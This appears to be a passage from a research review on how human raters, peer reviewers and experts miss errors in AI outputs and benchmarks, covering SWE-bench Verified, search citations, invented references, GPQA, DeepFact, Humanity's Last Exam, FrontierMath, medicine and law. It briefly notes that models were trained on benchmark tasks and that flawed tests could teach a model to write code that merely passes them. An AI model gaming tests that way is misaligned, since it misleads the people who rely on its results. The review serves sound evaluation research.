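Ready-made tests can cover cases a reviewer wouldn't think of, but they also contain errors that people miss. SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a reported problem and tests that the model doesn't see. Some tests fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three engineers reviewing each task independently. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

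OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82. The flaws lay in the tests and in how well they matched the task description, and not in the models' programs:

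- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the fix. One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program expects. Its tests looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentioned. A correct solution with a different function name would fail before the tests had examined what it did.
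- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description hadn't requested. The original fix for one mathematical function had solved three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- The remaining 7 had various other flaws.

These tests raise false alarms by reporting bugs in programs that do what the description asks. Three engineers had approved each task in 2024, so they either overlooked the flaws or considered them tolerable. A test that is too narrow is easy to overlook because the original fix passes it, and the reader has to imagine a different fix that also works to see the problem. The reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment had a similar difficulty with the negative number.

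The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 often failed them. At least 16% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, since the audit found 82 and did not cover every task. Choosing failed tasks also made the audit unlikely to find the opposite flaw, a test that accepts a wrong program. That flaw would matter more for training, where a model could learn to write code that merely passes the tests people try.

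Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks or their solutions.

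Flawed tests can also distort research on human reviewers. If a study used these tests as its reference labels, a reviewer who correctly approved a working program that failed a flawed test would appear to have missed a bug. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that set as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

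## Do raters check that a citation exists and supports the claim?

Some of the factual errors that Kabir and colleagues found in ChatGPT's programming answers were invented links. A rater can catch an invented link by clicking on it, but a citation can also fail when the link works. Suppose an answer about city transport contains this sentence, with a link to a report: "Free buses get people out of their cars. In Westerby, car trips fell by 8% in the year after the city abolished fares." The rater could make three checks:

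1. **Does the source exist?** The link opens a report by Westerby's transport department, so the citation passes. This takes a few seconds.
2. **Does it say what the answer attributes to it?** The rater searches the report for "8%" and finds on page 14 that car trips did fall by that much in that year. The citation passes again, after a few minutes.
3. **Does that support the sentence?** Page 16 explains that the city closed its main bridge to cars in the same month, and that few of the new bus passengers had ever driven to work. The fall in car trips is therefore poor evidence that free buses get people out of their cars, and the citation fails.

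A rater who looks up the source, finds the exact figure and stops at page 14 will approve the sentence with some confidence. To catch the error, they have to keep reading after they find the figure. Most studies combine the second and third checks and ask only whether the cited page supports the sentence.

### Usefulness scores and poor citations

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four services that searched the web and wrote answers with numbered links. They sent each service 1,450 questions, and 34 Mechanical Turk raters judged the answers. The raters had passed a qualification task and received personal feedback on it.

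The raters first scored each answer for fluency and usefulness, from 1 to 5. Only then did they open the links, which let the researchers calculate two measures:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

On average, about half the sentences lacked full support from their citations (recall was 51.5%), and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to (precision was 74.5%). A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does.

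According to one answer, the James Webb Space Telescope captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The answer linked to a NASA page about a different achievement, the first time researchers used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet. A rater who glanced at the page could miss the difference because the telescope, an exoplanet and the word "first" all appear there.

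| Service | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Raters found YouChat the most useful, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Across the four services, the correlation between usefulness and precision (the share of citations that support their sentence) was −0.96. This is weak evidence that raters prefer badly cited answers, because it rests on four averages that differ by less than 0.3 points on the usefulness scale. With so few averages, a single service can determine the result. The correlation between usefulness and recall (the share of sentences fully supported by citations), calculated from the table, is about −0.5, but only because of YouChat. Among the other three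 services, usefulness rises with recall.

Liu and colleagues' explanation for the link with precision doesn't involve raters being fooled. Bing Chat often copied text from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate but its answers less relevant. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Raters had good reason to find that answer less useful, whatever they thought of its citations.

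The scores show that raters can call an answer helpful and informative even when its citations don't support its claims. The raters gave these scores before opening the links, and raters who give a single overall rating may not open them either unless required to. When the same people had to check the citations, they reported unsupported sentences, taking about four minutes per answer for all the steps. So overall ratings probably miss some bad citations because raters don't check them. The study doesn't show how many bad citations the raters missed when they did check, because it measured how often they agreed with one another (at least 82% of the time), not how often they were right.

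### Do people vote for irrelevant citations?

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied people who had no instructions to check anything. Visitors to a public website typed in their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. The voters were users, not paid raters, but developers also use votes like these to compare models.

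The researchers modelled the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βx)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, x is the normalised difference in some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is the weight of that feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and x is 1, the answer with more citations wins about 55% of the time.

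For about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline split the answers into claims, opened the cited pages, and labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. By the same formula, both weights correspond to a win rate of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though they may have been too rare for the study to detect one.

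If voters had opened the links, supporting citations should have helped an answer much more than irrelevant ones. The near-equal weights suggest that many voters took a citation as a sign of quality without opening the link. Miroyan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer with more citations may also be better in other ways, such as covering more of the question. Longer answers also won more often (a weight of 0.334), and they have room for more citations.

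Labelling errors could also have made the two weights look more alike than they are. If the AI pipeline labelled some supporting pages as irrelevant, for instance because it had retrieved only part of the page, the "irrelevant" group would include good citations that deserved the votes. For some citations it correctly labelled irrelevant, the answer drew an inference that went only slightly beyond the page. A voter could open such a link, read the page quickly and still be satisfied.

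The voters were less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia and more likely to prefer those that cited technical sites, blogs or social media. People can see a site's name without opening the link, so this doesn't show that they read the pages. The researchers examined rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or not current enough.

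### Guiding raters with questions

Liu and colleagues' raters judged whole sentences, which can contain several claims. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) had raters check much smaller pieces. Software turned each sentence into short question-and-answer pairs, one pair for each detail connected to a verb or a noun that describes an event, and raters decided whether a source text supported each answer.

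One news article reported that a man with measles had died, that doctors had not established whether measles killed him, and that an inquest would open on Tuesday. According to a model's summary, the man had died of measles, an inquest into his death had already been opened and adjourned, and a post-mortem had failed to show how he caught the disease. The raters' questions included these:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Supported? |
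|---|---|---|
| Who died? | A man | Yes |
| How did someone die? | From measles | No |
| What has been opened? | An inquest into the death of a man | No |
| What did something fail to do? | Establish how he got the illness | No |

Someone who reads the summary straight through will recognise the man, the measles, the inquest and the failed examination, and may well approve it. To answer the questions, the rater has to look at how these details are connected.

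Cattan and colleagues trained crowd raters on Mechanical Turk and had three of them answer every question. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.67 for texts from the search engines Liu and colleagues studied and 0.72 for news summaries. In an earlier project, where people highlighted the unsupported words in such summaries, agreement was only 0.35.

The guided raters also checked 74 of the summaries from that earlier project. The earlier annotators had found no unsupported words in 20 of them. The guided raters approved 10 of these 20 and found an unsupported detail in each of the other 10. The researchers reviewed those 10 and judged that the guided raters were right about seven and wrong about one, while two could be read either way. So at least a third of the 20 summaries contained an unsupported detail that the earlier annotators had missed.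 One of these summaries said that the United States had suspended talks "to try to broker" an end to hostilities in Syria, but the article said that the talks were meant to sustain one.

The guided raters found a problem in 61 summaries. The earlier annotators had marked something in 54 of these and nothing in the other seven. If all of these problems were real, the earlier annotators overlooked about 11% of the flawed summaries. The seven summaries therefore don't show that they missed a third of the errors, though they may have missed further details in the 54 they had marked.

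So trained crowd raters can find unsupported details that other people miss. It's less clear how many they still overlook, because the reference label was the raters' own majority judgment. The training may also have helped as much as the questions did. The method is slow, since the 41 search-engine answers produced 1,296 questions, about 32 per answer. Raters were also given the source text, so they never had to check whether a source existed.

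### Invented references in accepted papers

None of the studies described here measures how often crowd raters miss invented references. The closest evidence concerns references in papers, not chatbot answers, and comes from peer reviewers, the researchers who decide which papers a conference accepts.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They extracted about 740,000 references, kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or a large preprint archive, and compared the titles with databases of real papers. Their measure of similarity was

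1 − d / L,

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. They flagged a reference if no real title scored at least 0.9. A 60-character title could therefore contain six wrong characters and still count as a match.

The software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked these by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such paper, or if the closest real one differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and the title. Only 295 of the papers contained an invented reference. The other 90% were false alarms, often because the software had misread the page. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers didn't check references to other kinds of publication and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

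| Conference | Accepted papers with an invented reference | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 20 of 7,236 (0.3%) | Academic researchers |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 275 of 10,606 (2.6%) | Academic researchers |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 51 or 53 of about 4,800 (1.1%) | GPTZero, a detection company |
| ACL 2026 | More than 100 | The conference's organisers |

EMNLP 2025 alone had 154 of these papers. In two-thirds of the 295 papers, the software flagged only one or two references, and a typical paper in the collection had 39. Sakai and colleagues argue that only a reviewer who knows the cited work well is likely to notice one invented reference among so many real ones. They add that reviewers often have little time and review unfamiliar topics.

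Opening a citation's link doesn't always reveal that the citation is fake. One EMNLP paper cited an article called "AI for language learning" and listed three researchers, a real journal, a volume and page numbers. No such article exists, but the link led to a real paper about a language model called Canine. A reviewer who only checked that the link opened a scientific paper would have accepted the reference.

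The organisers of ACL 2026 found invented references during final checks, after reviewers had recommended the papers. Software flagged possible problems, and senior organisers confirmed that the references did not exist. They rejected the papers and later announced that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process. In their statement, they called an invented citation a serious breach of ethics, whether a person or a model had written it.

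The NeurIPS count comes from GPTZero, which sells tools for finding invented references and so has a commercial interest in the result. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported at least 53 affected papers, while The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reported 51 of the 4,841 papers GPTZero scanned. Some of the references listed "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors. The conference's board told Goldman it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations. It also said that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since the authors might have asked a model only to format a reference to a real work.

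ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, checked for invented references before it accepted any papers. Its software often raised false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed case. They say there were many but don't give a number. Some reviewers had apparently missed them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that an analysis of papers still under review found more than 50 invented references, and that reviewers had given some of those papers 8 out of 10.

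These cases show that several expert readers can approve a document without looking up its references. The miss rate can't be calculated from them, because a count of accepted papers leaves out the ones that reviewers caught. ACL's organisers say reviewers identified many invented references earlier in the process, but don't give a number. If 100 papers with invented references were accepted, the miss rate would be 10% if reviewers had caught another 900, but 80% if they had caught only 25.

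Crowd raters could do better than peer reviewers because a chatbot answer may have five links instead of 39 references, and a project can pay raters to open every link. They could also do worse because a peer reviewer may know the literature well enough to sense that a paper doesn't exist, which few crowd raters could do.

It's also uncertain how many of the invented references came from AI. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors sometimes copy faulty entries from search tools or reference managers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore measures how many references matched no known work before language models were in use, and attributes only the later increase to them. Raters would check a reference the same way wherever the error came from.

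### Citation mistakes in research agents

Some newer AI systems use several agents to write long reports with dozens of sources. One agent searches the web and summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator agent writes the final report. A citation can go wrong each time one agent passes material to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces such mistakes in three leading open-source systems and sorts them into four kinds.

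| Mistake | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something that its notes do not fully support |
| Uncited input | Relied on a note that gave no source |
| Uncited output | Relied on a note with a source, but left out the citation |
| Insufficient citations | Cited some of the sources the sentence needs and left out others |

Raters can easily overlook a citation that supports only part of a claim, whereas a missing citation is visible on the page. Suppose an AI's report says that a company's sales rose by 12%, mainly because of exports, and cites one page. That page confirms the 12% but doesn't mention exports, because the AI took the explanation from another page and didn't cite it. A rater who searches for the number will find it and may not notice that the cited page doesn't support the explanation.

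Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three systems, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These figures measure the systems, not raters, and come from an AI judge, GPT-5 mini, which agreed with people on 76% of the 50 sentences they also classified. The figures show that missing and unsupportive citations are still a problem, but they aren't directly comparable with those for the search engines of 2023, because the reports are longer and the method is different.

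Hallucinations made up about 31% of the mistakes in AI-Q's final reports, compared with about 11% for MS-Agent and 95% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes instead of the web pages they came from, so a rater had no source to open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Because the source exists, a rater has to open the page and look for the number to catch the error.

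Hirsch and colleagues also tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. They either told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, or gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. On a larger set of questions, each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points from 64.5%, but the standard errors were about four points, so some of this gain may be chance. Precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the extracts. The reports' score on a standard measure of overall quality barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that score would have seen no reason to make either change.

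## What happens when checking a claim takes specialist knowledge?

A rater can open every page an answer cites and still approve a false claim because they don't understand what they read. ChatGPT's contractors missed some bugs partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries, and raters face the same problem with drug doses, contract law and genetics. Most raters have a search engine, so how many of these errors they catch depends partly on how well searching can replace training.

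### Searching without training

The best-known test of this is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. People with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did similarly qualified people from other fields, who could search the web freely but not use an AI system. These non-experts spent more than half an hour on a typical question and got 34% right. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards.

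Each question had four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. If the non-experts either worked out the answer or guessed, and k is the share they worked out, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.34

and k is 12%. Half an hour of searching by skilled people therefore settled about one question in eight. The researchers had paid the writers extra for questions that experts could answer and non-experts could not, so the figure doesn't apply to specialist claims in general.

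Answering a question is also a different task from checking an answer. If a non-expert rater works out their own answer to each GPQA question and approves the AI's answer only when the two match, they will approve 34% of the correct answers. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they will also approve 22% of the wrong answers. Their miss rate of 22% looks good on its own, but their false alarm rate is 66%, so their verdicts barely separate correct answers from wrong ones.

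Real raters see an answer and usually an explanation, which can make checking much easier. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. An explanation can also make checking harder, because a wrong answer may come with a fluent argument that the rater lacks the knowledge to fault. GPQA's non-experts saw no explanations, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger.

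### Experts checking claims in their own field

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested checking directly by having specialists verify claims from long reports by AI research agents. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to verify.

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as first author and reviewed papers in their area. The researchers chose current students because, in a pilot, professors were often less familiar with fine details. Each expert wrote six research questions within their speciality, and three AI systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote reports on them. The expert then picked one report from each system, choosing those they felt most confident about checking. Pay averaged about $30 an hour,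 and experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive all of it.

The researchers sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were central to the argument and those that an AI checker doubted. About a quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers created false claims by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes they had seen research systems make, such as misattributing a citation, reversing cause and effect, merging two separate facts, or dropping a qualifier. For true claims, they chose cited sentences that made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic, and had both a language model and a person confirm that the source supported it. The final hidden set had 143 claims, 120 of them with planted errors.

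Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. In each of three auditing rounds that followed, an AI agent checked the same claims. Where the agent disagreed with the current verdict, the expert read the agent's verdict and reasons, then decided whether to change the current one. The experts didn't know how good each agent was, and the researchers warned them that their own earlier verdicts and the agents' verdicts both contained mistakes.

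| Round | Agent the experts audited | Hidden claims judged correctly (of 143) | Claims needing expert work (of 621) | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 (60.8%) | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 (80.4%) | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 (85.3%) | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 (90.9%) | 182 | 5.7% |

Most of the hidden claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, compared with the experts' 60.8%. The experts had chosen the reports they felt surest of, but they still approved between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. They gave 56 wrong verdicts. If all 56 were approvals of planted errors, the miss rate was 47%. If 23 were rejections of the true claims, the other 33 were misses and the rate was 28%. After the third round, only 13 verdicts were still wrong, so the miss rate was at most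 11%.

### How often the experts followed a wrong agent

The experts may have deferred to the AI. Huang and colleagues tracked each hidden claim through an audit. Their percentages correspond to the following counts, which match the first-round totals.

| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert was right at first | 64 claims, all still right afterwards | 23 claims, 4 changed to wrong |
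| Expert was wrong at first | 40 claims, 32 changed to right | 16 claims, all still wrong |

Experts adopted a wrong suggestion in 2.8% of all cases. The more useful figure is 17%, or 4 of the 23 cases where the expert had been right and the agent was wrong, since experts could be misled only in those cases. They accepted good corrections 80% of the time. The agent alone was right on 73% of the claims, the experts alone on 61%, and the two together on 80%, so deference to the agent can't explain the joint result. The experts must have been fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, even on claims they had misjudged alone.

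The 16 claims that both got wrong make up more than half of the errors left after that round. Experts re-examined only disputed claims, so Huang and colleagues needed stronger agents in the later rounds that could raise new disputes.

Some of the improvement might have come without any AI, because the experts returned to the same claims in every round and the study had no comparison group that rechecked claims unaided. The study also appears to have had only five experts, since it tested 15 reports and each expert checked three. The planted errors may differ in difficulty from natural ones, though when the experts later saw how the researchers had made the hidden claims, they agreed with the intended verdict on 99.3% of them.

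Adding experts doesn't easily solve the problem, because expertise is narrow. In the pilot, Huang and colleagues asked a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning to check a report on retrieval, where a model looks up documents before it answers. Checkers mismatched in this way were often slower and made more mistakes, even though both topics belong to the study of language models. Second annotators from a slightly different field tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate. A project that hires "a computer scientist" to check computer science may therefore get someone who lacks the specific expertise the work requires.

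### Five minutes for a question in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also write and review the tests that developers use to measure AI models, and audits of those tests show which errors expert reviewers miss. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's reviewers were told to ask for precise questions with one objectively correct answer, but they did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take "more than 5 minutes", according to the passages quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025).

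FutureHouse audited answers in Humanity's Last Exam and found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of them (plus or minus 3.7 points). The audit covered 321 questions and used an AI agent and independent specialists, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

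Three of FutureHouse's examples went wrong in different ways:

- **A false assumption in the question.** One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element of which only five atoms have ever existed. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and published tables of the noble gases on Earth leave it out.
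- **A rule applied to the wrong case.** Another asked how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the American pharmacy standard as giving one hour for vials, while the contents of an ampoule must be used immediately.
- **A claim without a findable source.** A third answer held that adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found such records for related insects but none for snakeflies, and conceded that someone might have recorded it once in a place that is hard to search.

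The makers' selection method also concentrated errors. They kept a question only if leading AI models got it wrong, and a model that answered correctly was marked wrong if the official answer was mistaken. If experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, then 95 sound questions pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones pass too, because a model rarely makes the same mistake as the question's writer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 34% before any reviewer sees them. The 29% therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors, but it does show that a five-minute review was far too weak for a set filtered this way.

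Humanity's Last Exam disputes the size of the problem. Its own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when the review counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, a method the paper considers close to FutureHouse's. The paper argues that specialists often disagree on difficult subjects, so these rates are normal. That explanation seems fair for the snakefly question but is less convincing for the oganesson one, where the question itself is the problem.

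### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Disagreement between experts is a weaker excuse in mathematics, where most questions have one right answer. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by professional mathematicians, many of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. According to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after human review, the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 problems.

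The original estimate listed three sources of error: a fatally ambiguous problem statement, a mistake in the answer key, and a mistake in the program that checks submitted answers. A person who reads the problem and follows the solution might overlook all three. An expert reader tends to fill in a missing condition without noticing the gap, and may never run the checking program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Models ranked similarly on the corrected version but scored higher, as one would expect if the old version had marked some correct answers wrong.

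Even publication doesn't guarantee that someone will find an error. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the benchmark's first public example problem contained a formula that made no sense as written. The problem's author confirmed the error, which apparently nobody had reported before. Many people must have seen the problem, but few had a reason to work through it line by line.

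The jump from 7% to 42% may partly reflect different thresholds for an error. A problem that Epoch tidied in 2026 might have passed as acceptable in the first estimate. But different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The first reviewers probably missed most of what the later review found, even though they were mathematicians judging mathematics.

### Lay and expert raters in medicine

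Audits of tests don't show which errors a layperson would have caught, because that requires comparing how people with and without training judge the same answers. Some medical studies make this comparison. Their specialists, unlike the graduates in Wu and Aji's study, were trained in the subject they judged.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice on medicines. Three evaluators, called beginner, advanced and expert, judged 70 pairs of answers and noted which answers contained factual errors.

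| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers marked as factually wrong | Physicians' answers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 32 of 70 (46%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| Advanced | 23 of 70 (33%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Expert | 39 of 70 (56%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

If the expert's marks are treated as correct, the beginner missed at least 7 of the 39 faulty ChatGPT answers and the advanced evaluator missed at least 16. They missed more if they also marked answers that the expert accepted. The number of marks didn't rise steadily with training, since the beginner marked more answers as faulty than the advanced evaluator did. There was only one person at each level, so differences in how strict they were could explain the whole pattern.

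The evaluators agreed poorly about which answers contained errors (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486) but almost perfectly about which answer was better (0.943). Each of the three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. A rater can evidently choose the better answer without finding the mistakes in the worse one. This helps projects that collect only preferences when one answer is clearly better, but not when both answers come from similar models and differ by one wrong dose.

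Laypeople appear to distinguish much less between models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated several models' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated all the models favourably and about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. Both correlations are weak evidence because there were so few raters.

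*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) separated AI answers into high and low accuracy and had laypeople compare them with doctors' answers. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not significant. The study used older models, but the participants' difficulty had little to do with which model wrote the answer, because they had no medical knowledge to judge it by.

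### Errors that only physicians anticipated

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria written by physicians, to test the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. One general criterion is whether an answer contains anything factually incorrect. By that criterion, 93.4% of the summaries were free of errors.

For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had also named a specific false or harmful claim that an answer should avoid. In one case, it was the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The summaries made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. Passing the general check was no protection, since 28% of the summaries that had passed it still made an error that the physicians had named. (That this is above the overall rate suggests that the general check covered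 a different mix of questions.)

Monitoring every two weeks sounds responsible, so a rater would have no obvious reason to look it up. A physician would object because they know how quickly that drug accumulates. The study compared two sets of criteria rather than two groups of people, but the general check is much like asking a crowd rater only whether anything in an answer is wrong.

Missing content, rather than stated errors, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost. They did well on the most obvious danger, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency questions. But they left out the sort of information that physicians had listed in advance, and a layperson has no such list to compare an answer with.

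### Law

Research on legal answers offers more evidence about how they go wrong than about what different raters catch. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked AI systems about Indian contract law, including rules that the legislature had amended. The systems often confidently applied the old rule. The rate of wrong answers given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

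Laypeople have difficulty spotting an outdated legal rule in an AI answer. The rule was once correct, and years of judgments and explanatory articles repeat it, so someone who looks it up can find several genuine sources that confirm the answer. A lawyer would ask whether the law had changed since those sources appeared.

People who use AI for their own legal problems often don't check its output, or at least don't mention doing so. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about AI legal advice. In 17.3% of the posts, the user was reported to have independently verified the AI's output, and 13.1% documented wrong or invented law or citations. These posts can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because they come from people who chose to tell their story in public and they leave out any error that nobody noticed.

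*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers describe their cases in ways that make a wrong answer more likely, and are also the least able to recognise one, especially when it agrees with a popular misconception they already held. The paper doesn't measure this, but the argument also applies to crowd raters, who may share the same misconceptions.

### What an hour's search can settle

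Some of these claims look specialised but don't take specialist knowledge to check. The table sorts four of them by what a careful layperson would find in an hour and what they would need to know to interpret it. The last comes from a scientific fact-checking dataset that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

| Claim | What a search turns up | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 | It is synthetic, and probably a solid | Nothing special |
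| Adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar | Records for related insects only | Whether the absence of a record means anything |
| A punctured single-dose ampoule is usable for an hour | A slide that appears to confirm it | That the one-hour limit is for vials |
| The gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer | A study that found no convincing link with common variants | That a rare variant can still raise the risk |

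A layperson can settle the oganesson claim because the contradicting fact is in plain language and easy to recognise. The CHEK2 claim is much harder to settle, even with the right study open. Its researchers compared 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without, and found no convincing link between the disease and the common forms of the gene. But one rare mutation appeared in 0.7% of the women with cancer and 0.4% of those without. Carriers had about twice the odds of having cancer (odds ratio 2.26, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 5.15).

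A rater without training would probably stop at "no convincing association" and approve the claim. One who knows a little statistics might notice that the interval includes 1, the value for no effect, and approve it with more confidence. A geneticist would know that a study of this size gives an imprecise estimate for a mutation this rare, and that other researchers consider CHEK2 a gene that moderately raises the risk. The dataset's label for the claim was "true", and Huang and colleagues corrected it to "false".

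More time would not have helped much with that claim or the ampoule. The slide that seems to confirm the one-hour limit was on a Californian pharmacy regulator's website, and FutureHouse noticed that the slide also misleads AI research tools. A rater who finds it has an official source that appears to match the answer and no reason to think they should ask a pharmacist.

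## When people and AI judges disagree about a fact, who is right?

When a human rater and an AI judge disagree about a claim, one of them is wrong unless the claim is ambiguous. Several research groups have had people re-examine such disagreements without assuming that the first human verdict was right. These reviewers sided with the AI in 28% to 93% of cases, depending on the study. Much of that range seems to come from who the original raters were and what sources they could use.

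### Splitting an answer into claims

One verdict on a long answer hides a lot. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, as Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FACTSCORE* (2023). They therefore checked atomic claims. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into atomic claims, and annotators corrected the list. Other freelancers then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is

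FActScore = supported claims / all claims.

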